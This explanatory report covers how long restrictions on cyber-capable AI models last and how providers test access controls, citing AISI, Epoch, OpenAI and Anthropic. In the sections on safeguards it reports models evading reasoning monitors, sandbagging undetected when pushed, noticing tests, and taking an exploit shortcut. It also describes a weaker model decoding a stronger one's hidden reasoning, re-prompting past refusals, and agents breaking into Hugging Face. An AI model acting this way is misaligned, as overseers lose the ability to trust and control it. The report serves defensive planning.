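AISI's figures suggest that the gap in hacking skill narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026. Epoch used different tests, so its October figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

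### Why the real lead may be different

Developers can train a model to do well on public benchmarks without making it equally good at real work. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Some comparisons on private benchmarks have found almost twice the lag. Part of that difference may come from how the models are run, because researchers often test open-weight models through outside hosting services, which may give worse results than the developer's own service.

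A model can also be close to the frontier on average but far behind on the hardest tasks. The Decoder reports that AISI and CAISI, its American counterpart, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models and could not complete the hardest levels.

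Restricted models may be missing from these comparisons. Epoch includes a model only if it has enough public benchmark results, and it notes that the leading laboratories don't always release their most capable models. A provider wants to know how soon others will match an ability it is withholding, but a lag measured against publicly available models shows only how soon they will match abilities that anyone can already pay to use.

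AISI says its figure of four to seven months can't be used to predict how quickly open-weight models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In April 2026, those two models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. The time needed to match earlier jumps varied widely. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open-weight models took more than a year to reach GPT-4's level on a test of unusual programming problems. DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, arrived only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

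In June, Andrew Strait of AISI said that open-weight models might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems and could soon have cyber abilities similar to those of Mythos (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). Counting from April, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between September and November. The measurements above do not show whether one did.

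Both Epoch and AISI count from one model's release to another's, but lead time begins when the restricted model first has the ability. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. Rivals also hold models back. DeepMind trained Gopher in 2020 but didn't describe it publicly until December 2021, so outsiders learned that GPT-3 had a superior a year late. To correct for both,

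lead time = lag between releases + *a* − *b*

where *a* is how long the provider had its model before releasing it, and *b* is how long the rival had its own. The provider knows *a* but has to guess *b*.

### When smaller developers can afford it

The lags above depend on a few well-funded laboratories. A different calculation estimates when a developer with much less money could train the same ability from scratch. If the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years it is

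*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *r*^*t*

where *C*₀ is the cost today. To find when the cost reaches a budget *B*, set *C*(*t*) equal to *B* and take logarithms:

*t* = ln(*C*₀ / *B*) / ln(*r*)

For a capability that costs $100 million today, the answer depends heavily on *r*.

| Yearly fall, *r* | Time for the cost to halve | Until it costs $10 million | Until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
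| 6 | 4.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16 | 3 months | 10 months | 1.7 years |
| 60 | 2 months | 7 months | 1.1 years |

The cost falls because chips deliver more performance per dollar and researchers find ways to train the same model with less computing. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar doubled about every two years, a factor of 1.4 a year, and that better image-recognition methods halved the computing required every nine months, a factor of 2.5 a year. Multiplying the two factors gives an *r* of about 3.6.

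Actual prices give similar rates.

| Capability | Fall in cost | Period | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images with 93% accuracy | Over $1,000 to $5 | 2017 to 2021 | 3.8 |
| GPT-3's performance | $4.6 million to about a tenth | 2020 to 2022 | 3.2 |
| GPT-2's performance | $43,000 to $73 | 2019 to January 2026 | 2.5 |

Pilz and colleagues report the first two, though the lower GPT-3 price is a claim by a company that sold training services. The GPT-2 figure comes from Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who has trained equivalents of the model as a hobby. His 2024 version cost $672, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. The price therefore fell about 2.2-fold a year until 2024 and about 4.2-fold a year afterwards.

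For language models in general, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. This is the usual source for a rate of 3. The paper's 95% range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to rates between 1.8 and 5.3, so a rate of 6 is slightly outside it. The highest rate in the table comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an informal analysis posted in December 2025 about developers catching up with a capability that already exists. A rate of 16 lies between Scher's estimate and the slower ones. Both analyses measure computing, so if chips also became cheaper, the dollar cost would fall somewhat faster.

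The price records support a rate of about 3 or 4, but they describe old and fairly simple systems, and nobody has published a comparable record for finding software vulnerabilities. A provider should also repeat the estimate with a rate of 16, because a small company could then be able to afford the capability in ten months instead of two years.

The formula counts only the cost of the final training run. A developer also pays for staff, data and failed experiments, and has to know how to do the work. For a rival that already has $100 million to spend, the formula gives a delay of zero, but the actual delay depends on how quickly its researchers find a method that works.

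### Why the leader can stay ahead and still lose its restriction

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of cheaper training. More developers can afford any given level of performance (the access effect), and a developer with a fixed budget can reach a higher level (the performance effect).

Performance can be modeled as *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), where *i* is the money invested, *f*ₕ converts money into computing power, and *f*ₐ converts computing power into performance. As both functions improve over time, reaching a given *p* takes less investment, which is the access effect, and a given *i* yields higher performance, which is the performance effect.

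In an invented example, a capability costs $1 billion to train today and *r* is 4.

| Developer | Budget | First able to train the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | $1 billion | Today |
| Medium-sized company | $50 million | After 2.2 years |
| Small research group | $1 million | After 5 years |

When the small group reaches the capability, the leading laboratory's unchanged budget buys training that would cost about $1 trillion at today's efficiency. The leader is still far ahead, but anyone with $1 million can now train a model with the capability it once restricted.

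This is why Pilz and colleagues expect the biggest spenders to discover most dangerous capabilities first, and those capabilities to spread afterwards. The leader can use its better model for defence, but the older capability can still do harm. For example, a criminal with a year-old model that finds vulnerabilities can still break into a hospital that hasn't fixed the flaws that model can find.

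In their model, Pilz and colleagues first assume that budgets stay the same, that everyone benefits equally from better methods, and that developers use only what they train themselves, then relax each assumption. Leading companies have increased their spending much faster than others, which widens their lead. They also publish less than they did in 2019, so improvements spread mainly when employees change jobs. Weight releases and theft make capabilities spread faster, because they give models to people who couldn't afford to train them.

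Followers can also catch up where there is a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful. If the leader's model already finds every serious flaw in a program, improving it further gains nothing, while cheaper models continue to catch up. Some hacking tasks may have such a ceiling, but better models will probably remain useful for longer against large, well-defended systems.

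### One release is enough

The restriction lasts only until the first developer publishes an equivalent model's weights. Suppose four rivals each have a 20% chance of doing so within eight months, and their decisions are independent. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. In practice their decisions aren't independent, because rivals often learn from the same research and react to one another, but a provider should still base its estimate on the fastest rival willing to publish rather than a typical one.

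A rival that only sells access to its model can still restrict that access later, but one that releases the weights permanently loses that option, as AISI points out. The model's own refusals offer little protection. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got round this by asking again.

An open-weight release also saves everyone else the cost of training. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against $85 for the Claude models. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for about $1,000 per browser release, before the fixes reached users.

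The largest open-weight models still need expensive servers, but people can rent these, and smaller models improve quickly. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. AISI acknowledges that open-weight models also have benefits. A hospital can run one without sending patient data to anyone, and researchers can study its weights.

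### The invented provider's lead time

The hypothetical provider had its vulnerability-finding model for two months before giving the 50 vetted organisations access. The table gives estimates of how long the provider's lead will last, counted in months from when the model first had the ability.

| | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag between releases, from the hacking tests | 4 | 7 | 10 |
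| Extra time because the tests flatter open-weight models or the advance is unusually large | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Time the provider had its model before release | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Until anyone can download an equivalent** | **6** | **10** | **17** |
| Time the rival had its own model before release | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| **Until a rival laboratory has an equivalent** | **3** | **8** | **16** |

The first row uses the shortest and longest lags that AISI has measured. Its middle value is seven months because Epoch's more recent figure is close to that. The other adjustments are guesses, and the long case increases the lag by half because some private benchmarks suggest a much larger gap. The eight months of lead time used in earlier examples is the middle estimate for a rival laboratory.

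The relevant total depends on whom the provider wants to keep the ability from. In the middle case, a hostile state working with a rival laboratory could have it after eight months, while criminals might have to wait ten months for a downloadable model. Either way, vetted organisations cannot use the model for the first two months. In the short case, they would have only one month before a rival laboratory caught up.

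The lag may be short partly because of distillation, so better protection against copying could move the estimate towards the long case. Restrictions on chips and overseas data centres could too. The estimate would move towards the short case if a rival published its method or if a much stronger open-weight model became available for others to build on.

The provider can also measure its lead directly by repeating its student experiment. In that example, an open-weight model found 30% of the flaws after reinforcement learning alone, while the restricted model found 70%. Suppose those results date from the day of the vetted release, and a new open-weight model with the same training finds 42% three months later. At that rate of 4 points a month, closing the remaining 28-point gap would take another seven months. An equivalent would then exist 10 months after the release, or 12 months after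 the provider first had the ability. That is two months later than the middle estimate for a downloadable model.

Open-weight models improve in jumps with new releases rather than steadily, so the provider should repeat the experiment with each important release and replace the forecast with the new result. If an open-weight model finds 70% of the flaws, the provider has already lost its lead.

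## Testing access controls before the next model arrives

Anyone who designs an access control has to make assumptions about how capable the protected model is and what attackers can do. Designing and testing the control takes months, and in 2026 AI models improved fast enough to make those assumptions wrong before testing ended. Some controls become outdated slowly, such as an API that returns only text, which exposes no logits however capable the model becomes. Refusals, classifiers and capability tests become outdated much faster, so providers need to recheck them with every new model.

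A control can go out of date because the protected model becomes too capable for it, because attackers get better tools, or because the tests the provider uses to decide when to apply it no longer measure anything useful.

### The model outgrows its safeguards

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (10 December 2025) reports results from capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player hacks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI warned that coming models might reach the "High" level of its safety framework. Such models could eventually help with complex intrusions or exploits for unknown flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*.

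OpenAI, which assigns its models' capability levels itself, first treated a model as High in February 2026 and placed Astra at Critical on 1 September. A team that began a nine-month project on 10 December 2025, when OpenAI had no model at High, would have finished nine days after the company announced one at Critical. OpenAI says it strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch in between, so it didn't wait nine months, though a slower provider might have.

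The change matters most to safeguards that screen customers' requests. A weaker model needs a person to guide it through an attack, so a classifier can examine a series of revealing requests. A model at the Critical level may need only a general goal, in which case the classifier also has to check what the model does.

Reading a model's reasoning for signs of trouble can also become less effective. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model controls its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at this in some tests. These results come mostly from tests that told the model to hide something, so they don't show that it does so unprompted.

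A model can become too capable for its safeguards without getting a new name. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Claude Mythos Preview completed the institute's 32-step simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A provider that retests only when the product name changes would miss an improvement like this.

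### Attackers get better tools

A provider's safeguards could weaken over a year even if its model stays the same, because attackers use increasingly capable AI to write and refine their attacks. The best downloadable models have recently been about four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking skill. An attack method that requires a frontier model at the start of a nine-month project may therefore be available to anyone before the project ends.

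Newer models can also make attacks cheaper. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Astra scored higher than its predecessor on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. If the cost of attacks fell by as much, the same budget would buy more than three times as many attempts.

The number of attempts matters because an attacker needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that a safeguard survives *n* attempts is

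*P*(survives) = (1 − *p*)^*n*

A hypothetical safeguard that stops 99% of attempts has about a 37% chance of stopping 100 in a row if the attempts are independent. Real attempts rarely are, because a bad method may fail every time and a good attacker learns from each failure.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two kinds of jailbreak test that differ in this respect. The static test uses a fixed set of prompts that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. Those earlier models therefore do worse on it, and the comparison overstates the new model's improvement. OpenAI partly corrects for this by taking half the prompts from a "held-out" attacker, which it didn't use to produce training data.

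In the adaptive test, the attacker reads each answer and changes its approach over several turns. OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it gives no harmful help in any attempt the attacker's budget allows. A provider needs the static test to check that old weaknesses haven't returned, but only the adaptive test shows much about how the model will respond to a new attacker.

### The tests fill up

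In many access schemes, the provider restricts a model if it scores above some threshold on a capability test. The test stops working when every new model scores close to 100%, because the provider can no longer tell a model that has just crossed the threshold from one far beyond it.

METR, a research non-profit, measures AI models by their time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability. Task length is the time a human expert would need. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks by 34% and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Just over three months later, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

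AISI reached a similar limit in cybersecurity. Only six of its short-suite tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and solved the sixth after AISI removed its cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. Six successes are weak evidence about other long tasks. A model that could solve only 61% of such tasks would have about a 5% chance of solving all six tasks in a random sample.

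OpenAI has retired the two automated tests it used for its High level because models now do too well on them. Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on ExploitBench, one of the replacements, and Astra scored 100%, so that test already can't measure further improvement. On the harder ExploitGym, Sol scored 30.3% and Astra 42.4%, which leaves room to measure the next model.

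The perfect score may also overstate Astra's ability. In one ExploitBench task, OpenAI found that Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, so it exploited a different known flaw it recalled in the same software. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, which is more convincing evidence of its ability.

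A low score can also mislead, so a provider shouldn't relax a control because of just one. A model that detects a test may behave differently from the way it would with a customer. thezvi quotes OpenAI's observation that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without its monitors detecting it, when testers pushed it to do so.

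Outside testers can disagree about how capable a model is. According to thezvi, AISI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier of cyber ability, while the security company Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. Both could be right if they tested different skills, but a provider whose threshold depends on one tester's results would reach a different conclusion using the other's.

### What changes in nine months

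If a measure doubles every *d* months, then over *t* months it grows by a factor of

*g* = 2^(*t*/*d*)

AISI estimated in November 2025 that the time horizon of frontier models in cybersecurity was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, independently estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks.

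Suppose a team designs its control for models with four times the time horizon of the best one available when the project starts. With a safety margin of *m* and a project lasting *c* months, the margin lasts for

*T* = *d* · log₂(*m*) − *c*

months after launch.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in nine months | Life of a fourfold margin after a nine-month project | Life after a three-month project |
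|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.2-fold | 7 months | 13 months |
| Lyptus Research | 5.7 months | 3.0-fold | 2.4 months | 8.4 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 3.8-fold | 12 days | 6.4 months |
| AISI, from METR's software results | 4.2 months | 4.4-fold | Expired before launch | 5.4 months |

A team that trusted the November estimate would expect its control to last seven months, but at the February rate it would last 12 days. Shortening the project by six months makes the control last six months longer in every row. Doubling the margin would add only 4.7 months at the February rate, and the team would have to design for a model eight times beyond anything it could test.

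These figures are approximate. When AISI left out one model at a time, its February estimate of the doubling time ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, which gives nine-month growth of between 3.5-fold and 4.6-fold. METR (2026) estimated that correcting possible errors in the assumed length of its tasks would cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out any cut from zero to 60%. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a 30% cut equals about two and a half months of progress.

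A model that can handle tasks 3.8 times as long won't necessarily get past a classifier 3.8 times as often. METR (2026) found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders. A provider can use the arithmetic to estimate when to test again, but not to predict when a control will fail.

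### Seventy-five days with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, before it had a good defence against a kind of attack that others had already discovered. It presented stronger protection for hidden reasoning 75 days later, with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Capability growth explains little of the problem during that time, since the measures above would have grown by only 24% to 50%.

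The July copying campaign and the independent researchers' tests both began about two months before Astra's release. According to a general description in Tom's Hardware, the researchers gave a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, which wrote it out as plain text. The strong model's training to refuse such requests made no difference because the request went to the weaker model. Testing only the newest model would therefore have missed this weakness.

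The companies blocked the researchers' attacks after hearing about them, but evidently didn't block similar ones. In OpenAI's later comparison, automated attackers recovered Astra's earlier reasoning more than half the time under its original safeguards. OpenAI hasn't published the date of that comparison, so outsiders can't tell whether the company knew the success rate when it released Astra.

At that rate, collecting 1,000 reasoning traces would take roughly 1,900 requests, or about 25 a day over the 75 days. A single customer could send that many without exceeding an ordinary usage limit. There is no public evidence that anyone did this to Astra, and OpenAI's other defences might have caught anyone who tried.

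Nobody outside OpenAI knows when work on the new protection began, so the 75 days can't show how long it took to build. The older model, GPT-6 Astra, was also still exposed at the end of that period. According to OKdiario, OpenAI was still applying some of the improvements to it on 20 November. A sensible attacker with access to both models would choose the one with weaker protection.

### Retesting the invented provider's controls

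The provider of the vulnerability-finding model should start by writing down the assumptions each control depends on. In this invented example, it records five and decides in advance what it will do if one proves wrong.

| Assumption | Sign that it no longer holds | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't combine flaws into a working attack on a well-defended system | A new version does so in any of ten private trials | Keep vetted users on the previous version |
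| The best downloadable model finds at most 50% of the flaws in the private test | A new open-weight model finds more | Repeat the attack tests using that model as the attacker |
| Attackers extract hidden reasoning in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts | A test or an outside report shows a higher rate | Stop the API from carrying reasoning between requests until staff fix it |
| No other model on the API will write out this model's reasoning | Staff add or update any model | Prevent the two models from sharing data until tests finish |
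| The private test can still tell strong models apart | A model scores over 90% | Write harder tasks before relying on another result |

The third assumption needs a large test. If 100 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%. The provider would need about 3,000 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Even then, the result would apply only to attackers like those in the test. The provider should include adaptive attackers, including some it didn't use in training, and give skilled people time to try methods that the automated attackers lack.

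The fourth assumption requires a complete list of models, including older and cheaper ones and versions that run through cloud partners. The list can change quickly. Not counting image tools, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page shows documents for at least six other new or updated models between the two Astra releases, including GPT-6 Cyber, GPT-6.1 Terra and two updates to GPT-6 Luna. That is about one every 12 days, though the models may not all share an interface.

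A full evaluation can take longer than that. METR says its measurements typically take at least one to two weeks, although the runs should need only about a day. The process takes longer because the software breaks, tasks need repairs, and people have to check whether the model cheated. METR also skips some models because it lacks the capacity to test them all, so a provider can't assume an outside group will measure the model it is worried about.

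The hypothetical provider can handle frequent updates by running two kinds of test. It runs a short automatic test, which repeats every known attack, whenever any model or API setting changes. It runs the full adaptive test before each major release and whenever an update scores noticeably higher on the private set of flaws.

The provider should also give each control an expiry date. At AISI's February rate, a fourfold margin has about six months left after a three-month project, as shown in the table above. Two later models beat that trend, so the provider might choose four months instead. If the date passes without a successful retest, vetted users should automatically return to a more restricted version. Otherwise a busy team will be tempted to postpone the test and leave access as it is.

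Withdrawal needs similar rules, because staff may have little time to decide. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a rule for its own research. If monitoring suggests that a model has broken a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

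A vetted hospital would need more warning than an OpenAI research team, since the hospital may be partway through checking its software. The provider should tell customers beforehand which events could reduce their access and which version they would fall back to. It should also practise the switch, because staff will hesitate to use the older version in an emergency if it no longer works with the customers' tools.

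### How much carries over between models

Developers carry safeguards over from one release to the next. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.2 in December 2025, its *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) described the safeguards as "largely the same" as for the two previous models. A provider's identity checks, payment records, restrictions on logits and protection of its weight files work in much the same way for any model. Improvements in attackers' tools still affect some of these controls, but the provider can test them on a schedule that doesn't depend on its own releases.

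This argument is weaker for controls that depend on how a model behaves, because training a new version can undo what the old one learned. thezvi quotes OpenAI admitting that both GPT-6.2 models showed "regressions in jailbreak resistance". OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse. Astra had been OpenAI's most robust frontier model only 75 days earlier. A provider can reuse the design of its safeguards, but it has to test them again on each new model.

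### How far automated testing helps

AI can also speed up defence. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that searches for ways to make them misbehave. A defender has advantages over an attacker because it can run millions of attempts without losing its account, examine the model's internal workings and retrain the model against whatever succeeds.

OpenAI reports large improvements against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file so that a model reading it will follow them. In OpenAI's tests with GPT-Red, failures fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra, an 18-fold drop. Gray Swan, an outside testing company, used 1,810 attacks from its own contests and allowed 15 attempts per scenario. The attacks' estimated success rate fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, about threefold.

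The two tests count success differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the gap is what one would expect if a model learns to resist the kind of attacker it trained against better than other kinds. Automated attackers also search only where their designers let them, so one that queries only the newest model won't find that an older model can read the newest model's reasoning.

Automated testing can shorten a nine-month project considerably, especially by making it easy to repeat old attacks after an update. It saves less time on other work, such as deciding what risk is acceptable, updating cloud partners and investigating accounts that may belong to honest customers. Attackers can also automate their work, using any model that doesn't refuse their requests.

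### What a delay can buy

A developer that controls its release date can wait for the tests to finish. OpenAI did this with Astra. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. On 7 August it decided that Astra might reach the Critical level and required monitoring of every use of the model with tools. It released Astra 27 days later. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the launch had slipped by "a certain number of weeks".

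OpenAI reports that the delay involved substantial engineering work, and it estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. A significant number of research projects were still waiting in mid-August to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

Delaying a release keeps an untested model away from customers, which removes much of the risk that the model will outgrow its safeguards. The company still has to protect itself from the model while staff train and test it, which was the problem at Hugging Face. Waiting also doesn't slow attackers' tools or rival laboratories. A 27-day delay would use about a ninth of the invented provider's estimated eight-month lead over a rival. If the rival then released a similar model with weaker safeguards, the extra testing would have protected only the provider's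 customers and reputation.

Extra time before a release helps only with the risks the developer tests. OpenAI delayed Astra to improve protection against cyber misuse and unauthorised actions by the model, and it reported progress on both. But the stronger protection for hidden reasoning did not arrive until 75 days after the delayed release.

A provider can also delay one ability and release the rest, as OpenAI did when it limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. The invented provider could launch its model without the feature that carries reasoning from one request to the next if the model passed every test except the one for extracting hidden reasoning. Long tasks would be slower and cost more until staff fixed the weakness, but the 50 vetted organisations could start looking for flaws in their software.

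## Deciding what to restrict and how to use the time gained

Restricting a model only delays the spread of its abilities. The delay is most useful if people use it to fix the systems the model could attack. Anthropic and OpenAI gave defenders early access to their models in 2026. Anthropic's figures show that defenders found flaws much faster than they fixed them.

### Four ways to release a model

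| Option | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Open release of the weights | People can already download something comparable, or the ability helps defenders more than attackers | Nobody can withdraw the model |
| Public API with safeguards | The provider can tell most harmful requests from ordinary ones | Refusals of honest users, and some misuse |
| Vetted access | Attackers would benefit quickly, and a limited number of defenders can repair a lot | Everyone else has to wait |
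| No release | The provider can't yet protect the model or supervise any users | Defenders get nothing, and outsiders can't check the provider's claims |

A provider can start at the bottom of the table and move up as defences improve.

The choice depends on how long the lead will last, how much harm the ability would do if it spread, how much defenders can repair meanwhile, and what the people kept out lose. A simple formula for the value of waiting, compared with an open release today, is

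*V* = *T*(*H* − *L*) + *f* · *H* · *D*

Here *T* is the lead time in months, *H* is the monthly harm attackers would do with the ability, and *L* is the monthly loss to those kept out. After the ability spreads, defenders' repairs prevent a share *f* of the harm, and that harm would otherwise have continued for *D* months.

In an invented example, *H* is $10 million a month, *L* is $4 million a month and the lead lasts six months. The delay alone is worth $36 million. If repairs prevent 30% of the harm over the following year, they add another $36 million. If defenders make no repairs and those kept out lose $12 million a month, the delay costs society $12 million and open release is better.

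Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the formula helps identify where people disagree. *H* should include only harm by attackers who couldn't get the ability some other way, so someone who expects every serious attacker to copy the model will estimate that *H* is close to zero.

### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the delay an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The buffer begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and ends when the ability is widely available. She argues that governments should use this period to make society more resilient instead of trying to keep the ability scarce forever.

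Her argument depends on any given AI ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, getting cheaper over time. Governments can keep track of the few organisations able to train the best model at any given time, but not of everyone who can eventually afford an older ability. Toner compares a permanent ban to nuclear controls in a world where a bomb needs less and less uranium. Because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land, and they would still miss people.

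Toner supports short delays to open releases and better forecasting, since both lengthen the buffer. She would use the time to teach infrastructure operators about coming threats, build new defensive tools and plan for recovery from large attacks. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged more attention to adaptation alongside restrictions on what models can do.

Toner admits that the buffer may be too short if a new technique suddenly makes models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, or if several threats arrive at once. She also limits the argument to misuse by people and doubts that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

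Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, propose using the buffer for differential access, which means giving defenders powerful tools before attackers get them and helping defenders use them. They coined the term in a 2025 report, where they suggested a small coalition of developers and major software companies that would find and fix flaws in their own code. Anthropic set up something close to this a year later.

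According to Ee and Kraprayoon, a provider could choose which defenders get access by how many systems they protect or by how much harm a failure would cause. A cloud or security company can protect thousands of customers at once, while a water utility protects fewer systems but its failure would harm many people. The utility also needs staff who can supervise the model and install fixes without interrupting the water supply. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to pay for tools built for such organisations and to send engineers to install them. They cite an American programme spending more than $40 million on automated repair tools for hospitals.

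### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but gave it only to members of a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. The members included about 40 organisations in addition to 12 named partners, such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The Paypers' *Anthropic to extend Project Glasswing access to UK banks* reports that Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Partners had to keep their findings confidential until Anthropic dropped that condition in May, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

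By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare alone found 400. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws of all kinds in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. These repairs went much more slowly.

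| Stage reached by 22 May | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Assessed by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Found to be real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Anthropic reported some of the flaws without assessing them, because maintainers had asked for them directly. Maintainers had patched 14% of the reported flaws, or about one patched flaw for every 83 in the model's estimate.

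Anthropic explained that most reports were still within the usual 90 days that maintainers get before a flaw becomes public, and that it may have missed some patches. But it acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies repairing their own code did better. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product used Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, to patch over 2,100 flaws, though Anthropic doesn't say how many were serious.

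Security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complains that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic asks people to trust figures it won't explain. The complaint about patches fits the open-source results but not the Firefox ones. Schneier also denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. Mozilla's results suggest a large improvement on Anthropic's earlier model, but IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert hacking tasks against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error.

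On 2 June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says each had to meet the company's security requirements, and that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools, at least 500 times as many as the roughly 200 organisations it had admitted.

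### OpenAI's wider programme

OpenAI launched Daybreak in May. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (2026) describes three levels: GPT-5.5 with ordinary safeguards, the same model with fewer restrictions for verified defenders, and a more permissive version for testing attacks. Any organisation could ask OpenAI to scan its software. The review for the later Blue and Red tiers can include questions about applicants' cybersecurity skills and planned defensive work.

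In June, OpenAI let security companies build its model into their own products, so their customers could benefit from it without direct access. It also worked with the security company Trail of Bits on Patch the Planet, which helps open-source projects find and repair flaws. More than 30 projects had joined, including Python and cURL, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program*. OpenAI has since offered defenders $1 billion in Daybreak credits.

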